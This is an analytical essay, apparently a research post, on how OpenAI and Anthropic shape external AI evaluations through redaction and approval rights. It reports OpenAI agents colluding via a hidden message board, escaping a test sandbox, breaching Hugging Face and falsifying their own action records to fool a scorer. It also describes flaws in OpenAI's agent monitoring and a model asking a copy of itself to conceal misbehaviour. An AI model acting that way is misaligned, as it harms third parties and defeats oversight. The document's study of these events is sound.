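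The notes describe how companies treat outsiders, which is only indirect evidence of how they treat their own staff. A company may trust its employees with more secrets than it gives METR, but it also has more power over them because it pays their salaries and assigns their work. Some of the same people probably review both employees' research and outsiders' reports. Kokotajlo had described the growing influence of OpenAI's communications staff over employees' research, and the communications staff also had to approve several of METR's reports.

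METR's terms have varied a lot. Three of its reports each covered one OpenAI model. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Two projects took place inside OpenAI. One was a pilot test of its monitoring system, and the other was the investigation of the Hugging Face breach described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two more concerned Anthropic: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

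| Subject and publication date | What the company could do | What METR told readers about changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text | A staff member later listed the redactions |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Same as for GPT-5 | The review changed no conclusions or tone |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently, but had no right to approve the text | Apart from cuts noted in the report, no redaction was important to the conclusions |
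| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Same as for GPT-5 | The review changed no conclusions or tone |
| Hugging Face breach, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact | Apart from cuts noted in the report, no redaction was important to the conclusions |
| Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| OpenAI's monitoring system, October 2026 | OpenAI could redact the public summary | METR could not independently disclose redactions |
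| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### When OpenAI had to approve the text

METR tested the three OpenAI models under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI had also given METR sensitive information, so the company's communications and legal teams had to approve each report before METR published it.

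Readers know what OpenAI removed from the GPT-5 report because Lucas Sato of METR answered a question about it on the forum LessWrong. According to Sato, METR redacted some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI on 1 August, and further details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist". He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

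The checklist contained questions for OpenAI about matters that METR could not easily examine itself, such as whether anything in a model's training might make its test results misleading. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident in its results, so the redacted details concerned evidence that METR had found useful. Even when a redaction doesn't change a conclusion, it can make the conclusion harder for readers to check.

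METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains a clear example. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It estimated this model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes and projected that, if recent trends held, OpenAI's models might in the worst case reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To be cautious, METR used an upper limit of 20 hours, and argued that models below that limit were unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to keep themselves running outside human control.

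Readers can follow most of this calculation. METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had used an equally capable model internally for 60 days before the release, and it chose that figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. Later, OpenAI shared confidential information that made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit. In the report's table of OpenAI's assurances, METR says only that this information was related to its assumptions. Readers must trust METR's judgement of the information, and METR had to trust OpenAI because it did not independently verify any of the assurances in the table.

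METR attached almost the same footnote to this report and to the one on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the later version, METR defends the review as a reasonable way to avoid accidentally publishing a company's intellectual property. It says it had "an informal understanding" with OpenAI that the reviewers would look for confidential material, not approve METR's conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, or make any other changes it considered problematic. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

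OpenAI's reviewers approved that warning along with the rest of the report. The report also says that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It adds that OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI's approval of these statements supports METR's claim that the reviewers did not insist on a flattering report.

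However, METR's main conclusion was reassuring for OpenAI in all three cases. It found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of the kinds it had studied, and that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI therefore had little reason to break the informal understanding. It would have more reason to do so if METR concluded, based on confidential records, that a model was too dangerous to release.

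METR could still publish anything that depended only on public information. Once a model is on sale, for example, METR can test it like any other customer and publish its score. This option is less useful when the tests become less informative, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It considered neither number robust. To judge the model's capabilities, METR relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

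METR also warned that a future model that appeared to behave better might only have learned to avoid detection, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell the difference. If evaluators come to rely more on companies' private information, a right to block conclusions based on it will cover more of their work.

### Silent withdrawal

METR got better terms for the *Frontier Risk Report*. The four companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, to correct details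 or add information.

The report's main finding was that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make such a deployment highly robust against attempts to stop it. The companies' communications departments might have wanted to soften the first conclusion, but none had the power to do so.

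However, a company had the right to withdraw at any time before it approved the release of any of its information, and the public would not be told that it had taken part. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's criticism of it and then withdraw.

Suppose six companies join such an exercise and METR finds dangerously weak monitoring at two of them. If those two withdraw, the public report covers only the four with better monitoring. Everything in it may be true, but readers will think the industry is safer than METR knows it to be. METR named four participants in its 2026 report, and outsiders cannot tell whether any other company joined and then withdrew.

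A company could also gain influence from its right to leave without using it. If the company objects to a passage, METR has to consider whether insisting on it would mean losing everything else it learned there from the report. There is no public evidence that any company threatened to leave, but METR could take the possibility into account without a threat.

METR offered this option to get companies to join a pilot that had no established model. That may have been sensible, since the four companies that took part might not have joined on stricter terms. But it also makes the report unsuitable for estimating how common a problem is across the industry.

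### What a redaction summary statement covers

The *Frontier Risk Report* has a redaction summary statement, a line in which an outside author says whether a company withheld anything important to the conclusions. According to the statement, no company had redacted such information except where explicitly noted in the report. Wijk and colleagues used a similar statement for the Hugging Face investigation.

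A statement like this gives readers information they could not get themselves, without revealing secrets. It also discourages excessive redaction, because the evaluator may say on the first page that the company removed crucial evidence. No frontier developer is known to attach such a statement to its own researchers' papers.

METR acknowledged, however, that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, so the statement does not mean that they redacted little. METR said it had not noted these cuts individually because it did not think they mattered enough to its conclusions about risk. It called this a subjective judgement.

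Readers may care about questions that the evaluator did not set out to answer. Suppose an evaluator visits the company with the imaginary coding assistant and concludes that its monitor catches most serious cheating. The evaluator also notes in the draft that engineers once switched the monitor off for nine days and told no one, but the company redacts that sentence. The evaluator could honestly say that the redaction was not important to its conclusion, which was about how well the monitor works when it is on. But a regulator deciding whether to trust the company's managers would have found the redacted sentence more useful than the rest of the report.

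The statement also covers only what the company removed, not what the evaluator chose to leave out. METR acknowledged that needing good relationships with companies had affected its decisions, including which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies.

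METR listed its omission of hard-to-defend claims among the effects of its relationships with companies, which suggests that it might have kept some of them if it had not needed the companies' cooperation. Leaving out such claims is good practice, whoever they embarrass, but it would be useful to know whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard.

The lack of comparisons is a greater loss for readers. Someone choosing between two companies' products, or deciding which company to regulate first, needs to know which has the weaker safeguards. METR had seen inside four companies, so it was in a rare position to judge. But a company that expected to come last in a public ranking would have had a strong reason to withdraw.

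### The pilot inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. The two organisations announced the results on 22 October, according to the Reuters article *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, published in The Straits Times.

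The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to get around security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

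OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The public therefore does not know whether OpenAI removed anything from it. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which drew on a CNBC story, the evaluators said they had not designed the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

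Security is a good reason to keep much of the 61-page report private. Instructions for hiding from a monitor would help an attacker, and perhaps an AI agent that came across them. Some of that danger should have passed once OpenAI fixed the flaws. But another company's monitor may have the same weakness, and that company could look for it sooner if it had more detail than a broad summary provides.

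Security concerns do not explain why METR and Redwood could not say whether OpenAI had made redactions. A sentence such as "OpenAI removed two passages, neither important to our conclusions" would not help an attacker. OpenAI had accepted a similar statement in the Hugging Face report, published eight weeks before the summary of the pilot. The difference may be due to timing, since the two organisations presumably agreed to the pilot's terms before work began in July. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

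OpenAI said that the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards. That matters, because an evaluation can make a company's systems safer even when the public learns little about it. But like a report from a consultant the company had invited in, the summary is good evidence that the flaws it describes existed and only weak evidence that there were no others worth mentioning.

### Whether an evaluator that needs access can be candid

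METR defends confidentiality review by arguing that companies will share more if they know the information will go no further. The GPT-5 evaluation supports this. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said OpenAI had given evaluators more access than usual, which allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models", according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. She thought OpenAI deserved credit for it.

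METR can also work without a company's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations published since 2023. Companies had no involvement in three of them, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. No developer could redact those three reports, but an evaluator working this way can study only models that are already public. It cannot find out how a company's own agents behave inside the company's systems, which is what METR most wanted to know in 2026.

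Companies also have some reason to worry about leaks. In 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and later probed its computer systems. METR said in its *Updates* that it believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to protect what companies tell it. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

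The risk of leaks justifies letting a company remove technical details. It is a much weaker reason to let a company block a conclusion, because an evaluator can usually say that a safeguard is inadequate without explaining how to defeat it. Sometimes the conclusion itself reveals sensitive information, such as that a new architecture has made a model harder to monitor. The company could then ask the evaluator to withhold only that part, and the evaluator could tell readers that it had left out something important.

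The objection to METR's position is that an evaluator cannot be fully candid about companies it depends on for access. The main problem is access to unreleased models and internal records, which METR cannot buy. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and says that donations fund its work and that it discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot avoid. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Companies do give it free use of their models, but with that much money it could probably buy a good deal of access to the public ones.

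A commenter on METR's post about the *Frontier Risk Report* wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR's own account largely supports this, since METR says relationships affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. Even so, METR published the finding about rogue deployments, the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. METR seems candid about serious problems but more cautious about minor ones and about saying which company is worse. Outsiders can't be sure of this, because they see only the problems METR decided to publish.

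Better terms would reduce the pressure on evaluators. Apollo Research's terms do not let OpenAI redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, which makes them firmer than the informal understanding METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo and OpenAI could still disagree about a finding that is both confidential and unfavourable. METR has called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public.

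Companies may also be starting to need evaluators more. thezvi noted that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety, and did not mention Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. A company that has made such promises would be embarrassed if a respected evaluator quit or if the company ended the work early. That gives the evaluator some bargaining power, but only if its contract allows it to tell the public what happened.

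## Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, to measure how well its AI agents could attack software. It had turned off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages anyway. Some reached the internet and found login credentials left exposed by users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 700 agents joined an attack on the company, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems and copied private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

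Hugging Face published a post-mortem on 29 July. On 26 August, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page report on their own investigation. OpenAI had full control over its own report and could redact METR and Redwood's, but it is not known to have had any power over Hugging Face's. Differences between the accounts may therefore show how a company's review changes a text, but they may also arise because the organizations had different roles and evidence.

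### What each report covers

OpenAI's account covered more than three months of events and the company's plans, while Wijk and colleagues focused on a single week.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' misbehaviour before July | Dated account starting on 20 April | One transcript from June |
| OpenAI's response to early alerts | Several missed chances to act | The July outage and restart, without any judgement of the response |
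| Size of the group | No count of agents or messages | About 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Agents' own words | One real message and one invented example | Dozens of messages and extracts from their reasoning |
| The prompt | Missing | A paraphrase |
| Role of training | Charts and examples from earlier training | Out of scope |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Covered | Out of scope |
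| Remedies | Several pages | Out of scope |

Most of the gaps in METR and Redwood's report come from its scope. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later.

OpenAI's own report contains the most embarrassing facts about its management. In late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were again using such a board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that they had taken over the system they were using to communicate. It shut that system down, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios led its coverage with the missed warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before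 Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed the June alert, which the outside investigators do not mention and which a company that cared only about its image would have left out. But its explanation of why nobody acted is thin. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance, but it does not say what the team that saw a message board in May did about it. It also does not mention the two employees' reported warning to executives about monitoring, though it concedes that it had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning more on internal coding than on research.

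Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have checked its more reassuring claims either. OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also reports that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the test. METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents the same summer, which is a good reason to test the monitoring claim. However, their Hugging Face investigation excluded safeguards and remedies.

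### The missing prompt, code and messages

Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report did not include the prompt its researchers had given the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a company can use unchanged or rewrite. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment on this.

The wording of the instructions matters because agents that ignore a clear rule are a more serious problem than agents whose instructions invite them to try anything. Wijk and colleagues provide some of the missing detail, reporting that the instructions told each agent to exploit only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. They do not quote the instructions or mark them as redacted, so it is unclear whether OpenAI objected to publishing the text or the researchers thought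 a paraphrase was enough.

Forlini also noted that OpenAI's report included no code and none of the striking agent messages its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Hugging Face's post-mortem is a few pages shorter, yet it contains lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. The two documents probably differ partly because they serve different purposes, since code from a real attack helps security staff elsewhere recognise a similar one. OpenAI could also argue that working code for the flaws its agents exploited is easier to misuse than a description.

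OpenAI seems to have left the messages out of its account because it preferred a drier style. Secrecy and security don't explain the omission, since OpenAI had already shown some of the messages to a conference audience. Wijk and colleagues report that when one agent discovered the others, its reasoning began, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI wrote that additional agents found the message board over time, which is accurate but gives a much calmer impression of the week. Outside lawyers took part in OpenAI's response to the incident and may have influenced the style, though no draft that would show this is public.

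### Where the accounts conflict

The two August reports give different reasons for the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test problems. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In their account, the agents had already found a way to produce the correct answer to any problem, but wrongly expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it.

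The two accounts could each be partly right. The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89. When it had to choose one main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

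The reports therefore differ more in emphasis than in fact. OpenAI's explanation, stealing answers, is milder because it amounts to ordinary cheating. Breaking into another company to learn how to disguise cheating is closer to a cover-up, which is what Forlini called it. OpenAI had received drafts of the outside report and presumably knew of its different conclusion, but OpenAI's own report does not mention the disagreement.

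Hugging Face's evidence cannot show whether the agents were looking for answers or for clues about the scorer. In its July report on the post-mortem, Fortune (2026) wrote that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the post-mortem, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Hugging Face could see which files the agents took, but an agent with either aim might have copied the same dataset, and the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records.

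The two accounts also conflict on tampering. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which an agent falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different records from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report says whether they do. The investigators guessed that a scoring model would have read the same kind of transcript they did. OpenAI's main remedy is to monitor what agents think and do, so outsiders need to know whether agents can falsify the records its monitors read.

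Timing alone may explain the conflict. The investigators discovered the successful tampering during their last visit, on 15 and 16 August, and sent OpenAI a new draft on the 19th. OpenAI may have written its own sentence by then. Its staff could have corrected or explained that sentence in the following week, but the investigators could not have asked them to, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

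Other discrepancies look like ordinary mistakes or different ways of counting. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while the investigators write that it found two working sets. Neither number makes OpenAI look noticeably better.

The sources largely agree on how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Drawing on the Black Hat talk, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's report gives the same account. Hugging Face could easily have contradicted this part, since its own staff were involved in the conversation.

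### The investigators' terms

OpenAI's 29 July agreement with METR and Redwood covered seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI requested one of the seven, on whether the ExploitGym test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, since the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its problems are impossible to solve in the intended way, and those problems drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But the question also shifted some attention from OpenAI's models to the test.

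METR had published a list of suggested questions for such investigations the day before. The agreement did not include three topics from that list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI discusses the last of these in its own report. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during training and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it, but outsiders have only OpenAI's analysis of this.

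The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts and soon received about 200 more, but they warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI first chose to continue without it because it would take much longer to assemble. On 12 August, after its own check showed that the investigators had only about 30% of the relevant activity, OpenAI invited them back to study a more complete set. They spent six days there in total and read, mostly with the help of AI, about 1,300 transcripts covering just over 90% of activity on the main message board.

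The investigators learned only on the last of their extra visits that agents had successfully falsified records. In a two-day inquiry, they would have missed one of the report's most important results. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data, but it could have declined to invite the investigators back.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and interviewed nine researchers. They could not run new tests on the main model involved because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. To read the very long transcripts, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. In one case the model failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

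OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It commented on drafts four times in August, and the investigators made changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. By contrast, METR had said that OpenAI's review did not change the tone of earlier reports on the company's models.

### What OpenAI's review changed

Some effects of the review are visible because Wijk and colleagues marked them. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. In several places, "[Excitement]" replaces what an agent wrote. Companies guard raw reasoning partly because rivals can use it to train their own models, but a few dozen more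 short extracts would not have helped a rival much. Readers lost some of the best evidence for judging how deliberate the agents' behaviour was.

OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI said in its own report, published the same day, that it had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Outsiders can't tell how much the removed context would have added to that.

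Both reports are vague about how long OpenAI let the agents work. OpenAI writes that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and that some allowances were "far beyond" those in its products. METR and Redwood's report has brackets in place of the size of an agent's remaining budget. Competitors might learn something about OpenAI's methods from the exact figures. But other developers would want them so they could estimate when their own agents might start behaving this way.

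The changes to emphasis and tone are harder to assess because the investigators describe them only in general terms. Without the drafts, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's staff corrected exaggerations or persuaded the investigators to move an alarming finding further down the page.

The agreement itself left a larger gap than any of these changes. The report's summary of its redactions can be completely accurate even though the investigators did not examine why OpenAI failed to stop its agents in June.

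### How independent the inquiry was

The title of METR and Redwood's report includes the word "independent", which a sceptic could dispute on several grounds. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the evidence and the software for analysing it, and could remove non-public facts from the report. Government investigators of an air accident can usually demand records, extend their inquiry to the airline's management and publish without the airline's consent, but METR and Redwood could do none of these things at OpenAI.

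The investigators also acknowledged in a footnote that they had been aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They said this had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims.

They answer the broader objection by saying that early access was worth the restrictions. They thought it very valuable to bring in outside researchers while OpenAI was still investigating, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI let them read more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and they thanked its staff for answering questions and collecting data during an unusually busy period. If they had insisted on an unrestricted inquiry, OpenAI might have refused, leaving the public with only the company's explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face.

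The content of their report gives them considerable support. They published the number of agents involved, a less flattering motive than the one OpenAI gave, and evidence of falsified records. They also found that no agent had tried to alert a human, though a few had briefly considered it. A company with full control over the text would probably have made the two reports agree before releasing them on the same day.

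The investigators were therefore fairly independent in answering their questions, but much less so in choosing them. Future investigators can cite the inquiry as a precedent when they ask for full transcripts, but companies can also cite it to insist on choosing the dates and keeping their managers' decisions out of scope. OpenAI's later dismissal of Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during the inquiry, may also make employees elsewhere less willing to take on that job.

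Some improvements would take a company little effort. OpenAI could have shown the investigators its report a few days early and let them list any facts that conflicted with their own report. The investigators could then have asked which logs OpenAI meant when it described them as unaffected by tampering.

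## Redacted risk reports at Anthropic and the legal rules on redaction

OpenAI did not show METR and Redwood its own report on the Hugging Face incident before publishing it. Anthropic has been more open with its risk reports, in which it argues for a particular view of how dangerous its models are. It has given METR the full text and asked it to say publicly whether the company had good reason to withhold passages from everyone else.

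### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic published its first risk report on 28 October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the organisations that used it, for example by tampering with safety research or hiding flaws in code. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The report explained that it was practice for a requirement the company expected to face later. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, Anthropic would have to write a similar argument about risk for any model that passed a certain level of ability.

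Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that would make misuse easier, and commercially sensitive text whose disclosure would not benefit the public enough to justify the harm. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, its wider technical staff and METR could all read the unredacted text. Anthropic asked METR and the Alignment Stress-Testing Team to comment on the redactions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered how much Anthropic had withheld, whether its stated reasons were true, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found that the redactions were small and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. The redacted passages covered how the company filtered training data, how it trained its models, how model generations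 differed, and the status of some internal research. METR thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance.

Only two sets of missing details mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better methods) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. METR could not directly verify this estimate. The other set described how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. If a new model is a much bigger leap than it appears, experience with earlier models is a poor guide to its behaviour. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the details private but recommended that it summarise them for readers. The final version mentions that METR received the compute estimate and gives some detail on Opus 4.1.

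METR's questions led Anthropic to find a more serious problem than any redaction. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. A model penalised for writing about bad intentions may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledges that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning.

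Anthropic had apparently been wrong about its own training, so a reviewer who checked only the redacted passages would have missed the error. METR also wanted to test Anthropic's answers, which remain private, by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had managed only one interview by the time it published.

METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in response. Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement and made no changes to it.

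### Five gaps in the Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The report contains five redactions, each marked with a one-sentence footnote.

| Passage with the redaction | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary mistakes suggest it could not reliably hide its goals | Intellectual property |
| Automatic filters check much, but not all, of the training data | Intellectual property |
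| Claude could sabotage research at other AI developers | Intellectual property |
| Opus 4.6 differs only moderately from Opus 4.5 | Intellectual property |
| A second employee must approve access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Public safety |

METR read the redacted passages and found that their labels were not entirely accurate. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one of the four passages withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR did not say which one. It would have labelled the fifth redaction "public safety and operational security". It also thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Still, METR judged that the public would have learned little about the risk from any of the five passages.

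Anthropic argued that Opus 4.5 and the later model were similar enough for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to be reassuring about the later model. METR had seen private information about how much the scale and training had changed between the two. It thought the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer strong assurance, though it classed this as a minor issue. During Anthropic's review of METR's text, METR reworded one minor issue, probably this one, to reveal less about those changes. Readers can therefore see that METR disagreed, but not the information behind the disagreement.

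Anthropic privately told METR about methodological problems in its own experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the test than Anthropic had reported. That made the model look slightly safer, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

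METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was reasonable to use in March, but it wasn't available when Anthropic decided to release the model in February.

### Evidence outside the published text

Anthropic also published a broader risk report in February 2026. One section covers the danger that AI could automate scientific research, including research on AI itself. METR's review of that section, published in May, is more critical than its two earlier reviews.

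Anthropic had made no redactions in the section that it wanted METR to assess. However, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey. METR did not consider whether Anthropic should have published this material. Without a marked redaction, readers of a one-sentence survey summary may not realize that details were left out.

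The main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The company reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

METR obtained the questions. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero. The survey's introduction also said that Anthropic would use the answers to help decide whether the model had reached the danger level. METR thought that the introduction and the survey's title could make employees somewhat more likely to give reassuring answers.

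Five of the 16 had initially given a higher answer, as Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. After contacting them, Anthropic counted all five as having said no. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the others hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about the risk if it had relied solely on the report. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate a field of research.

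METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that accounted for the corrections METR expected. METR (2026) recommended reading the first, which records the miscounted answer. Anthropic could have vetoed both reviews but let METR publish them without redactions. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block a whole review.

In its third risk report of 2026, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the use of filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) pointed out other admissions, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access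 to sensitive resources.

A company that redacted mainly to protect its image would have been tempted to withhold these facts. Anthropic published them, which is good evidence that it does not simply hide embarrassing findings, though outsiders still cannot tell what it left out.

### What Anthropic says it will publish

Anthropic's main public statement on withholding research is in a 2023 essay on its core views about AI safety. The company said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Rohin Shah mentioned this safety argument for secrecy but was unsure about it. Withholding this work also keeps valuable methods from competitors, so nobody outside the company can tell which reason matters more in a particular case.

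For capability research, this practice is stricter than the six-month embargo reported at Google DeepMind. Anthropic has drawn fewer complaints about it, perhaps because its researchers knew about the practice when they joined. Google's researchers had worked under more open rules before the company tightened them.

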